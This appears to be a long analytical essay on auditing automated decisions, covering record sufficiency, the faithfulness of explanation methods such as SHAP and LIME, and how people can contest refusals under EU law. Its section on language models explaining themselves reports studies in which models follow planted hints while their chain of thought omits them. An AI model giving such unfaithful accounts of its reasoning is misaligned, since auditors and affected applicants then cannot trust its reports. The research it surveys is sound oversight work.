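Even a trail that covers every supplier may leave out the reasons for a decision. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that a tool history can prove that an agent sent a message without showing who authorised the recipient or which policy allowed the message. Such a record may be enough for engineers to fix a fault but give the person affected almost nothing to use in a dispute.

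In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) asks what a record must contain when somebody has to settle a question that was open to dispute. The record must be true. A reader who has only the record and the items it cites must also be able to explain the decision, see its limits, derive it again (or see why that is impossible) and challenge it. Brandes turns these uses into ten questions, including which rule the decision-maker applied and how, what the decision does not establish, and where someone can challenge it.

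Brandes separates four properties that a single traceability score can easily blur:

- Conformance: the fields are filled in and consistent. Software can check this.
- Adequacy: the answers are specific enough to use. This needs a reader.
- Fidelity: the record is true. This needs evidence from outside the record.
- Merits: the decision was right. A sufficient record doesn't guarantee this.

Conformance to the template proves very little. Brandes's original template accepted a record in which all 19 fields that answer the ten questions were empty. Brandes then made 164 faulty copies of three invented records. The template's own check rejected the 51 with a section missing but none of the other 113, which three additional checks caught. Brandes chose the faults, so these results don't give an error rate for real records. Another record, in which a split vote had been changed to a unanimous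 one, passed all four checks and contained no sign of the change.

Real records have similar weaknesses. When an online platform restricts a user's content, EU law requires it to give reasons, and platforms send a version of these statements to a public database. Brandes examined 25 statements, one from each of 25 platforms. A language model graded them, and Brandes checked the grading. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the content broke the rule, although the form has a field for this. One platform entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts.

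People also falsify records. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 practitioners. According to Brandes's summary, most of those who said that record-keeping had changed their organisation welcomed the change, but some described colleagues altering records. In one account, staff changed records in bulk before an audit and reversed the changes afterwards.

A sufficient record is still very useful when a decision is wrong. In one of Brandes's invented cases, a system is supposed to flag changes to a medical trial made after patients began to enrol, but it flags a change made earlier. The record gives the rule and both dates, so a reader can find the error. The bank's record could do the same for the loan applicant if it included her payslip next to the income figure. If it included only the figure, an auditor could fully trace the refusal without learning that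 the income was wrong.

Traceability is the easiest of the three properties to measure because much of an auditor's work is counting entries and comparing records. The log either names the right model version or it doesn't, and the auditor can often check this against a second record. Explainability depends on what a particular person understands, and contestability on what happens after someone objects. But even if the bank had every link for the woman's refusal, and an outsider had confirmed them all, the record would show only €2,100, the model version, the cut-off and an officer's confirmation four seconds later. It would not show whether the officer read the file or whether a fair lender would have refused her.

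## Explainability: does a high score mean the explanation is true?

Even a complete log doesn't show how the model got from the woman's recorded income to a refusal. Explanation methods are meant to show this, usually by altering the application and seeing how the score changes.

A simplified version of the bank's model might use only income and time in the current job. The bank refuses any application that scores below 60. The woman's file lists an income of €2,100 a month and one year in her job. The bank compares her with a typical approved applicant, who has an income of €3,100 a month and five years in the job.

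| Monthly income | Years in job | Score |
|---|---|---|
| €3,100 | 5 | 70 |
| €3,100 | 1 | 66 |
| €2,100 | 5 | 58 |
| €2,100 | 1 | 48 |

The woman's score is 22 points below the typical applicant's. Low income lowers the score by 12 points for someone with five years in the job but by 18 for someone with one year, so part of the gap comes from the combination of low income and a short time in the job.

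Feature attribution divides the gap among the inputs. SHAP uses a rule from game theory to do this. It changes the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages each input's effect across the orders. If income changes first, it takes off 12 points and the short employment then takes off 10. If employment changes first, it takes off 4 points and income then takes off 18. On average, income accounts for 15 points and employment for 7, which add up to the 22-point gap.

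LIME generates many altered copies of the application, collects the model's scores for them and fits a simple formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. If only copies with a single change counted, LIME would attribute 18 points to income and 10 to employment. These add up to 28 because both include the 6 points that come from the combination. Both calculations are correct, but they divide the same refusal differently.

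A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have altered the decision. The woman would have scored 66 and got the loan with an income of €3,100, but would have scored only 58 with five years in her job. The counterfactual is probably the most useful explanation for her, because she actually earns €3,100.

### Five ways to score an explanation

*Unifying VXAI*, a January 2026 review by Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, found 362 publications that proposed a measure of explanation quality or a variant of one, and sorted the measures into 41 groups. Eighteen groups directly concern fidelity, the review's word for faithfulness. Few of the measures come with a threshold for a good result, so an auditor who learns that a bank's explanations scored 0.8 usually can't tell whether that score is good.

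The review covers only measures that a computer can calculate. Once tests with people are included, an auditor is likely to meet five main kinds:

| Measure | How the bank might use it | A false explanation that could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Feature removal | Replace the input named in the letter and see how far the score moves | One naming an input that moves the score only because the replacement makes the application look bizarre |
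| Stability | Explain the same application again, or a similar one, and compare | "Short employment history" on every letter |
| Agreement | Compare the rankings from SHAP and LIME | One that both tools produce because they share a weakness |
| Simplicity | Check how much of the result a few inputs account for | Any single wrong reason |
| Tests with people | Ask applicants whether they understood the letter | A clear, plausible letter with the wrong reason |

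Stability and agreement are still worth checking because a bad result on either is a warning, though a good result doesn't show that the explanation is true. LIME chooses its altered copies at random, so it can explain the same decision differently from one run to the next, and a bank could hardly defend a reason that depends on chance. *XAI-Units* (2025) notes that researchers have also documented disagreements between LIME and SHAP.

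Only feature removal tests faithfulness directly, and it has two common versions. Comprehensiveness measures how much the system's output changes when the tester removes the inputs listed in the explanation. Sufficiency measures how close the output stays to the original when the tester keeps only those inputs.

In the loan example, an explanation that names income does well on both. Replacing the woman's income with the typical figure raises her score by 18 points. If the bank keeps her income and replaces only her time in the job, she scores 58 and is still refused, so her income is enough to explain the result. An explanation that names employment does worse. Replacing her time in the job adds only 10 points, and if the bank keeps it and replaces her income, she scores 66 and is approved.

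### When faithfulness measures disagree

With more inputs, the measures can contradict each other. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) constructs a model with four inputs and an output of 20. Removing one input at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The paper then compares three explanations, each ranking a different pair of inputs highest.

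The table adds a third measure, infidelity, to sufficiency and comprehensiveness. An attribution implies how much the output should fall when someone removes an input. Infidelity is the average squared error in these predictions:

infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

| Explanation | Top two inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Output lost when only the top two remain (lower is better) | Output lost when the top two are removed (higher is better) |
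|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation comes first on one measure. Explanation A perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single input but comes last on the other two measures. This can happen because inputs work in combination. Removing input 1 lowers the output by 12 points, yet inputs 1 and 2 on their own produce an output of only 1. A software company that wanted a good report could calculate all three measures and publish whichever one favoured its product.

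Even a single measure can give different rankings, depending on what the tester puts in place of a removed input. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs by deleting the pixels that each method ranked as most important. The ranking of the methods changed when they changed only what replaced those pixels, such as a plain colour or random noise. They also proved that this can happen even with a simple linear model. The group of methods that came out best depended on whether inputs were replaced with zero or had random noise added.

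The bank would also have to choose how to "remove" an applicant's income. It could set it to zero, to the average or to that of a typical approved applicant. The training data may include no full-time employees with zero income, so the model's score could change simply because the application is unusual. Removing income can also have no effect because another input, such as annual income, carries the same information. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends using several measures and reporting where they disagree, which would at least stop a company from publishing only the most favorable result.

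An auditor usually can't settle the disagreement by looking up the correct explanation, because that would require already knowing how the model reached its result. Researchers can build artificial models or datasets with known answers, but a method that works on those may not work on the bank's model. They can also compare explanations with reasons that people have written down but, as Dembinsky and colleagues point out, this tests whether people find an explanation plausible. If a model refused applicants because of their postcodes, an accurate explanation would probably score badly.

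Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures disagree because nobody has specified what the explanation claims. "Income was the main reason" could mean that income contributed most to the gap, that income alone was enough for a refusal, or that a higher income would have changed the result. Each claim needs a different test to determine whether it is true.

They apply this to the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. A notice must give the "principal reasons", and these must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method related to SHAP for choosing the reasons. In an example by Shanklin and colleagues, an applicant has four problems. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit checks add 2.5.

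The Wells Fargo method splits the joint effect, giving 2 to each of the first pair. A notice with room for two reasons would therefore name late payments and credit checks. But correcting either omitted factor would lower the risk score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor would. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use incorrectly, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

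Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone doesn't always work either. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one makes no difference, so the ranking would leave out both. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) finds that when several reasons apply to a refusal, giving any single one fails, even if anyone can read the rules behind the decision. A bank should therefore state what its reasons are supposed to mean before an auditor chooses a test for them.

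### The Explainability Debt Score

Pathak's Explainability Debt Score shows what can go wrong when an indicator of explainability includes no test of faithfulness. It is part of the TRACE framework, and it grades each explanation with the formula given earlier:

Q = 0.5 × confidence + 0.3 × agreement + 0.2 × stability

A decision counts towards the debt if its best explanation has a Q below the required minimum. In Pathak's case study, the firm required a Q of at least 0.75 for the system as a whole and 0.90 for transactions above $10,000.

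The name "confidence" is misleading. For SHAP, it is the share of the variation in the prediction that the eight highest-ranked inputs cover, so half of Q measures how concentrated, and therefore how simple, the explanation is. Dembinsky and colleagues treat brevity and fidelity as separate properties, and *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) likewise classifies concentration measures under complexity instead of faithfulness.

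Suppose a model relies equally on 40 inputs. In an accurate explanation, the top eight account for only 20% of the total, so the confidence score is 0.20. Even with perfect agreement and stability, the explanation scores 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.60 and fails. A tool that attributed every decision to the same single input would get perfect scores for confidence and stability, and would need an agreement score of only 0.17 to pass. A model's owner can also design the model so that attribution methods give innocent-looking explanations of biased decisions.

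Pathak tested the framework for a year on a fraud-detection system at an unnamed financial firm. The system handled 50,000 transactions a day with a stable accuracy of 98.46%. Each week's sample had 500 decisions, 60% drawn at random from all transactions and 40% from those above $10,000. A separate daily check failed if any sampled high-value decision fell below the stricter threshold.

| Week | Debt score | High-value check |
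|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | Pass |
| 13 | 0.14 | Pass |
| 26 | 0.17 | Pass |
| 39 | 0.20 | Fail |
| 42 | 0.19 | Fail |
| 52 (audit) | 0.23 | Fail |

Pathak reports that the score was rising by 0.008 a week, that a forecast in week 26 predicted it would breach the firm's 0.25 limit in week 50, and that it did so in week 52. The paper therefore describes the audit failure as mathematically predictable six months in advance.

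This account doesn't match the table. A rise from 0.11 to 0.23 over 51 weeks is about 0.0024 a week, less than a third of the reported 0.008. The forecast doesn't follow from either rate. Starting from 0.17 in week 26, the score would reach 0.25 in week 36 at the faster rate and around week 59 at the slower one. There was also no breach to predict, because 0.23 is below 0.25.

The paper's other main finding is that transactions above $10,000 made up 12% of the volume but contributed 0.18 of the 0.23. If the score is an average over all decisions, 12% of them can contribute at most 0.12, even if every one fails. At the 62% failure rate Pathak gives for this group, they would contribute only about 0.07.

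The deliberate oversampling of large transactions doesn't make the figure consistent with the score. If large transactions make up at least 40% of the sample and 62% of them fail, they contribute at least 0.248, more than the entire score. The failures may well have been concentrated in large transactions, but the published numbers don't show how strongly.

These could be reporting errors, but this case is the only evidence Pathak offers that the score works in practice. Pathak is the sole author and has filed a provisional patent application covering parts of the framework. Outsiders cannot check the result without knowing the firm or seeing the weekly data. Even a perfectly documented rise in the score would show only that explanations had become less concentrated, consistent or stable, not that they were less accurate. The framework includes a monthly check on whether experts accept the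 explanations, but Pathak reports no results from it.

Two parts of the design are worth keeping. It tracks explanations over time, since their quality can change while accuracy remains steady. It also scores high-stakes decisions separately, so that thousands of routine approvals can't hide bad explanations of a few large refusals. A bank could combine both with a better measure by sampling refusals each week, replacing the inputs named in the refusal letters and recording how often the scores change as the letters imply.

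### Whether explanations help people find mistakes

A loan officer given a faithful explanation could still fail to notice that the applicant's income is wrong. Dembinsky and colleagues cite a 2021 study by van der Waa and colleagues, which found that people more readily trust predictions that come with an explanation, often without examining the explanation carefully. If that happens at the bank, adding explanations to the officers' screens could make the four-second confirmations worse.

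Officers who do read the explanation can't tell from it alone whether it is correct. If it attributes a refusal to the applicant's postcode, either the model relied on the postcode, which calls for withdrawing the model, or the explanation tool made a mistake, which calls for replacing the tool.

*Explainability in Focus*, Stumpf, Teso and Daly's report of a 2025 research seminar, notes that many studies of explanation methods never test them with people. It distinguishes perceived understanding, which a questionnaire can measure, from actual understanding, which can be tested by, for example, asking someone to predict what the system will do next. Only actual understanding is much use in an audit. The report also lists the auditor's own trust in the system among the most important measures for auditing. This seems unwise, because a persuasive but false explanation would increase that trust.

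One group at the seminar sketched a suitable experiment. Medical experts would review a model's answers on 20 images, including about three wrong answers, and correct any mistakes they found. Only some of the experts would see explanations. This is only a plan, but a bank could add the same comparison to its test with planted mistakes, using 20 files of which three are wrong.

The bank should report separately how many mistakes each group catches and how many correct answers it overrules, because overall accuracy doesn't show either number. An officer who accepted every answer would catch none of the three mistakes and still be right on 17 of the 20 files. An officer who caught two of the mistakes but wrongly overruled two correct answers would also be right on 17.

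Understanding also depends on the inputs. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, developed and statistically validated two short questionnaires that measure how understandable an input is, one for numerical inputs and one for categories. In their loan example, an applicant can understand a refusal for low income much more easily than one for low "character". The questionnaires would help a bank avoid obscure inputs when it designs a model. But a high score does not show that an explanation is true, because people would understand "income" just as well in a letter about a model that ignored it.

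### When a language model explains itself

SHAP and LIME calculate an explanation from a model's responses. A language model can instead write its own explanation, often as a chain of thought, which is the step-by-step reasoning it produces before its answer. If the bank's AI agent recommended a refusal, it could supply a page of fluent reasons without a separate tool, but there is no guarantee that those reasons led to the recommendation.

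*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit something that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite something that didn't. In one example, a model must choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. If the woman's sex helped her but the model mentions only her problem-solving skills, its explanation is incomplete. If those skills made no difference, it is also unsound.

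Researchers mostly test for incompleteness by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. The hint might be a remark that a professor favours option B, or a note that appears to come from the grading system. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In a 2025 study, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

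*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Across 498 questions and 41,832 runs, the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Seed-1.6-Flash had the lowest rate of acknowledging the hint when it switched, at 39.7%, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest, at 89.9%. Training methods and model family predicted the rate better than size did.

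These rates depend heavily on the method used to decide whether a model has acknowledged a hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases. The first searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested". The second sent the cases that this search missed to a panel of three AI judges. The third asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the model had treated the hint as a reason for its answer.

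| Cases | Phrase search | Search plus AI panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |
| Hints appealing to the user's or an expert's opinion | 96.8% | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first under the phrase search and panel but seventh under Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. Most of the disagreement is about what counts as acknowledging the hint. A model might write that a professor favours B, work through the problem as if ignoring the professor, and then choose B. The phrase search counts this as faithful, but a stricter judge may not. For hints based on someone's opinion, the panel method accepted 883 cases that Claude rejected, and Claude accepted only two that the panel method rejected.

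An auditor who reads that a model is "95% faithful" therefore needs to know how faithfulness was graded. Even the strictest of these methods tests for only one planted influence, so an explanation that mentions the professor's influence may still omit other reasons for the model's answer.

Where the model mentions the hint also matters. In a simple keyword count, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress the acknowledgement, which may be true, but final answers are also usually much shorter than the reasoning and would leave out a lot anyway. Whatever the cause, a bank that wrote its refusal letters from the final answers alone would omit most of the acknowledgements.

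The bank's agent would also receive much of its information from databases and documents instead of from a user. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tested how 15 models responded to cues about a preferred answer. All 15 acknowledged the influence most often when a user stated the preference openly, and least often when it was implicit in something a tool returned. The study combines two rates:

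hidden influence = rate of following the cue × (1 − rate of acknowledging it)

If a model followed a cue in 60% of cases and acknowledged it in a quarter of those, the cue would have influenced 45% of its answers without being acknowledged. Both rates matter, because failing to mention a cue does little harm if the model rarely follows it. OLMo rarely followed or mentioned cues that came through a tool.

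Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without artificial hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes earlier work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which models could answer "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?", with reasoning to support each answer. The paper's own method changes the prompt to test whether a proposed explanation correctly predicts what the model does. In its tests of Qwen3-8B, a small model, with reasoning switched on, tools for examining the model's internals gave no improvement. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), models also make mistakes in their written steps and still reach the right answer, so the steps as written can't be how they reached it.

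The counterfactuals a model gives for its own decisions are no more reliable. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) finds that models tend to suggest changes that are either much larger than necessary or too small to alter the answer. An agent might tell the woman that she would have got the loan on an income of €10,000 a month, which is true but useless. Or it might suggest €2,300, even though it would still refuse her at that income.

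*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, argues that models' explanations of their own answers help others predict how the models will answer related questions. If so, the explanations contain information about the models even when they are incomplete. But the explanation failed in one of the study's examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married manager earned more than $50,000 and gave the person's occupation as the main reason. When the researchers changed the person to Black and divorced but kept the occupation the same, Claude reversed its prediction. Its first explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Because both changed at once, the example doesn't show which one mattered.

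A chain of thought can therefore be good evidence of a problem, but it is poor evidence that no problem exists. If the bank's agent writes that it marked an applicant down because of her surname, the auditor knows what to investigate. If it writes only about income, the surname may still have affected the decision. The auditor can check by again submitting paired applications, this time changing only the surname.

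## Contestability: does a score show that wrong decisions get overturned?

A refused applicant can use an accurate explanation in two ways. If the bank tells the woman that she would have got the loan on €3,100 a month, she could find a better-paid job and apply again. This is recourse, which means accepting the decision and changing something about herself to get a different one. Or, if she already earns €3,100, she could send in her payslips and ask the bank to reverse the refusal. This is contestation, which means trying to show that the decision was wrong.

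Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that recourse and contestation need different information. Recourse advice should name things a person can change, such as work experience, but someone who suspects discrimination needs to know whether the result depended on race, sex or age. Giving recourse advice does a company little harm, while a successful challenge may damage trust in it or lead to a lawsuit. A bank could send every refused applicant useful advice on improving their credit without ever admitting a mistake.

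### What it takes to show that a decision was wrong

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what evidence should persuade a lender to reverse a decision by the lender's own standards. The lender wants to lend to people who will repay. It can't see the future, so it aims to follow a rule:

approve if p(x) > τ

Here p(x) is the true probability that someone with data x will repay, and τ is the lowest probability the lender accepts. In practice the lender has only a model's estimate of p and whatever data are on file, and either can be wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish four levels of contestability, with the strongest grounds for a reversal first:

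| Level | What the applicant can show |
|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision was wrong about her: she would have repaid |
| Epistemic contestability | Her true data justified a loan under the lender's own rule |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about her or someone similar |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is wrong for her or someone similar, though every decision may still be right |

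Only the top two levels justify a reversal. Almost every model makes mistakes about some people, so a mistake in the applicant's neighbourhood is weak evidence about her own case.

According to Freiesleben and colleagues, the usual explanation methods reach only the bottom two levels, even when the applicant combines them with correct common sense about lending. A counterfactual can conflict with the belief that similar people should get similar decisions. A LIME explanation can conflict with the belief that a higher income shouldn't hurt. An Anchor, a simple rule that nearly always predicts the model's decision for similar applicants, can conflict with the belief that certain facts are enough for approval.

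A model trained on German credit data refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. A model that approves only the slightly larger loan is clearly flawed. But perhaps it should have refused both requests, in which case pointing out the inconsistency wouldn't help the applicant. The model was also deliberately poor. It classified 68% of applicants correctly, while calling everyone creditworthy would have been correct for 70%.

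In a slightly altered version of their counterexample, each applicant has a single score between 0 and 1, which equals the applicant's true chance of repaying, and the lender wants to approve anyone above 0.5. Its faulty model instead approves people between 0.25 and 0.75, so it refuses an applicant at 0.20 and approves a very similar one at 0.26. The first applicant can prove that the model made a mistake, but the mistake was approving the second applicant.

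The argument about Anchors is weaker. Its counterexample has an applicant at 0.55 and a rule for refusing people below 0.5, so the rule doesn't cover the applicant. If a correct rule for approving people does cover an applicant, then refusing her was wrong, assuming her data are accurate. This follows from the rule alone, without the Anchor. The conclusion that explanations aren't enough therefore still holds, but an applicant with a reliable rule is in a better position than Freiesleben and colleagues suggest. Her difficulty is finding a rule without exceptions, since even a very high salary may not justify a loan to someone with large debts.

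### Evidence that could justify a reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that wrong input data, neglected evidence and disagreement between equally good models can all justify a reversal. Wrong input data are the most convincing of these grounds. The woman could point out that her real income would have lifted her score above the bank's cut-off. This argument assumes that the model is otherwise right, which the bank can hardly dispute while it relies on the model. To make it, she needs to see the data on file and find out what the model would do with the correct figure.

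Neglected evidence is information that the model never considered. A student accused of using AI to cheat could show drafts and a version history, and a loan applicant could show a signed contract for a better job. Freiesleben and colleagues support the use of such evidence with a theorem that, on average, using more information does not increase the number of wrong decisions ideal models make.

The theorem holds if the lender's threshold is 50%, but it can fail at other thresholds. Suppose a bank lends only to people with more than an 80% chance of repaying, and 200 applicants each appear to have an 81% chance. It approves them all, and 38 default. If the bank had known beforehand that half of them had a 79% chance and half an 83% chance, it would have refused the 100 with a 79% chance, of whom 79 would have repaid, and approved the other 100, of whom 17 would have defaulted. It would have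 made 96 wrong decisions instead of 38.

The extra information still helps the bank by its own standards. Its 80% threshold implies that a default costs four times as much as turning away a good customer, and with that weighting the total cost falls from 152 to 147. So there is a good case for considering new evidence, though doing so may not reduce the number of people wrongly refused. Applicants will also tend to submit only the evidence that favours them, and the bank has no model for weighing it. Freiesleben and colleagues expect the result to be a negotiation.

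Disagreement between models arises because developers make some choices arbitrarily, such as the random numbers used to start training. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose the bank trains 100 such models, and 60 refuse the woman while 40 approve her. Whichever answer is right, at least 40 models are wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues would report the smaller share to the applicant:

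disagreement = min(share refusing, share approving)

This disagreement is a lower limit on the chance that a randomly chosen model gets her case wrong. It can't exceed 50%, so it can never show that a refusal was probably wrong. It is also 5% both when 95 of 100 models would approve her and when 95 would refuse her. If the bank's model refuses her, she has an excellent complaint in the first case and almost none in the second. The bank should therefore tell her what share of the models would approve her and what share would refuse her. Even a 95 to 5 split in her favour would justify a review without proving the refusal wrong, because models trained on the same data can share a mistake.

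### Explanations as a reason to look again

Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that is enough to trigger a review from evidence that is enough to overturn a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues hold explanations to the second standard. The German credit example easily meets the first, because a bank that learned of it should check both the file and the model. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that a nearby error can be a weak starting point for a challenge.

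Explanations can do more in cases of discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside. Huang and Grote think that "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" may be a sufficient basis for a challenge, even if race was not the main reason or a smaller change would also have led to an interview.

Other cases need more work. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, was turned down for low-skill jobs after personality tests. Contesting the rejections meant showing that better test results would have got him an interview, that his results were connected to his illness, and that the illness didn't matter for the work. He had reports from earlier jobs that could help with this, but another applicant with the same test results might not have them.

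Many explanations are true of any one decision, and the company usually chooses which to send, so it can pick one that reveals nothing damaging. Ruling out discrimination may also take many counterfactuals, because changing an applicant's race or sex alone might not change the decision even if changing both would. With five yes/no characteristics, there are 31 combinations to check.

Huang and Grote propose letting people put a limited number of their own "what if?" questions to the model, with help from a case worker. The limit protects trade secrets and private data. The scheme would be expensive, and they leave open how much cost is reasonable. For errors in the data, they recommend a much simpler scheme: showing people their records and asking whether they are correct. If the bank had done this, the woman could have corrected her recorded income before it refused her.

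### What people need in order to object

*Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes several ways a challenge to a decision can fail. People may not know why the decision was made, may get an explanation they can't verify, or may have evidence but nowhere to take it. Even when there is an appeals body, its standards may be unrealistic or it may be unable to provide a remedy.

Research is mixed on whether explanations encourage people to object. *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) describes one study in which explanations made people feel more fairly informed but didn't, on their own, lead them to question the decision process. In another, counterfactuals revealed inconsistencies in the system, which led people to challenge it. When people in design workshops were asked to invent ways of contesting decisions, many of their ideas were closer to explanations. These studies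 measure how people feel and whether they object, so they don't show that people who receive explanations get decisions overturned more often.

People may also need expert help to recognise a good argument. Huang and Grote imagine a model that predicts chronic fatigue for a patient because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so the prediction is reasonable for most people. But this patient has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause a build-up of iron in the body. He could use the explanation to challenge the prediction only if he knew how diet, iron and fatigue are related.

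Schmude and colleagues also interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation about a real system at CAF, a French welfare agency. The system covers 13 million households and flags about 100,000 a year for detailed investigation. The experts distinguished challenges in court from those made through other channels, and individual challenges from collective ones. Collective action matters because a household can't tell from its own file whether the system flags some groups, such as single parents, more often than others. The experts also warned that explanations and appeals are not effective if the policy behind the system is flawed. Welfare claimants might have different priorities from these specialists.

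### Rights under the GDPR

The AI Act's right to an explanation has no practical effect yet, but the GDPR already gives people some of what they need. Article 15 lets them obtain the personal data an organisation holds about them, so the woman could ask for her file and find the wrong income. Article 15 also entitles them to meaningful information about the logic involved in automated decisions covered by Article 22.

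Article 22 restricts decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and are based solely on automated processing. Where a contract or consent permits such a decision, the person affected has the right to human intervention, "to express his or her point of view and to contest the decision". The officer's confirmation could therefore weaken the woman's claim, because the bank could argue that a person made the decision.

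The EU Court of Justice made that argument harder to make in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that an agency's automated score can itself be a decision under Article 22 if a lender draws strongly on it. The case concerned a score from an outside agency, but its reasoning would probably help someone whose bank follows the score on every application. In February 2025, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet, the Court held that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how a company actually used their data to reach the result, and that handing over a complex formula isn't enough.

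Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR also supports access to their three kinds of evidence. Their argument is convincing for wrong data, since people can already see their data and have them corrected. It is fairly convincing for neglected evidence, because a right to express a point of view would mean little if the reviewer could ignore it. It is much weaker for a right to know how many alternative models disagree. None of this guarantees that a decision will be overturned, and the GDPR specifies very little about how a company must handle a challenge.

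### Measuring channels and measuring corrections

Most of the Contestability Assessment Score's points for contestation depend on what an organisation provides, such as a free appeal or a deadline. Measures of what happens to appeals are more informative, but an organisation can do well on most of them too without correcting many mistakes:

| Measure | How a bank could do well and still leave mistakes uncorrected |
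|---|---|
| An appeals channel exists | Reject every appeal |
| Share of appeals answered within 30 days | Reject them all on the first day |
| Number of languages | Translate the form but not the decision |
| Appeal rate: appeals ÷ refusals | Encourage appeals and reject them |
| Reversal rate: reversals ÷ appeals decided | Discourage all but the most obvious cases |
| Correction rate: wrong refusals reversed ÷ all wrong refusals | Undercount the wrong refusals |

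The reversal rate is the most tempting of these because it seems to show whether appeals work. Suppose two lenders each refuse 4,000 people, 500 of them wrongly, and every reversal is correct.

| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 500 | 500 |
| Appeals | 100 | 1,000 |
| Reversals | 60 | 250 |
| Reversal rate | 60% | 25% |
| Correction rate | 12% | 50% |
| Wrong refusals left in place | 440 | 250 |

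Lender A has the higher reversal rate but corrects far fewer of its mistakes. Perhaps its appeal form is hard to find, so only people with very clear evidence persist. Lender B's form is easy to use, so it receives many weak appeals as well as strong ones.

In practice, nobody could fill in the first row from the appeal records. Lender A's records would look the same whether it had wrongly refused 60 people or 3,000. Applying its 60% reversal rate to all 4,000 refusals would suggest 2,400 mistakes, and doing the same for Lender B would suggest 1,000. Both estimates are wrong because the people who appeal aren't a random sample of those refused.

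The records also don't show whether the reviewers were right to reject an appeal. Perhaps only 250 of the 500 people Lender B wrongly refused appealed, and it reversed all of those refusals. Or perhaps all 500 appealed and the reviewers wrongly rejected half of their appeals. Lender B would report the same figures in both cases, although it would need to tell more people that they can appeal in the first case and would need better reviewers in the second.

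### What happens to appeals against online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act lets people challenge decisions by online platforms to remove content or suspend accounts. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million such decisions through the platforms' own systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. The Commission doesn't give the total number of decisions alongside these figures, so they don't show what share of decisions users appealed.

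Users can also go to independent bodies outside the platforms. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026, when this body received more than 24,000 disputes, about 12,400 of them eligible. It made 10,285 decisions:

| Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Overturned the platform after reviewing the content | 1,714 |
| Upheld the platform after reviewing the content | 1,193 |
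| Decided for the user by default because the platform didn't supply the content | 7,378 |

Appeals Centre Europe reports that it overturned 59% of the platform decisions it could review. The figure would rise to 88% if it included defaults, which are decisions made without the content needed for a review. Reviewed reversals make up 17% of all its decisions. The 59% is the best guide to how often its reviewers disagreed with the platforms, but it leaves out the defaults, which are nearly three-quarters of the cases. Most defaults were about suspended accounts. More than 5,000 disputes about suspended accounts were eligible, but the body received the content it needed and made a reviewed decision in fewer than 150.

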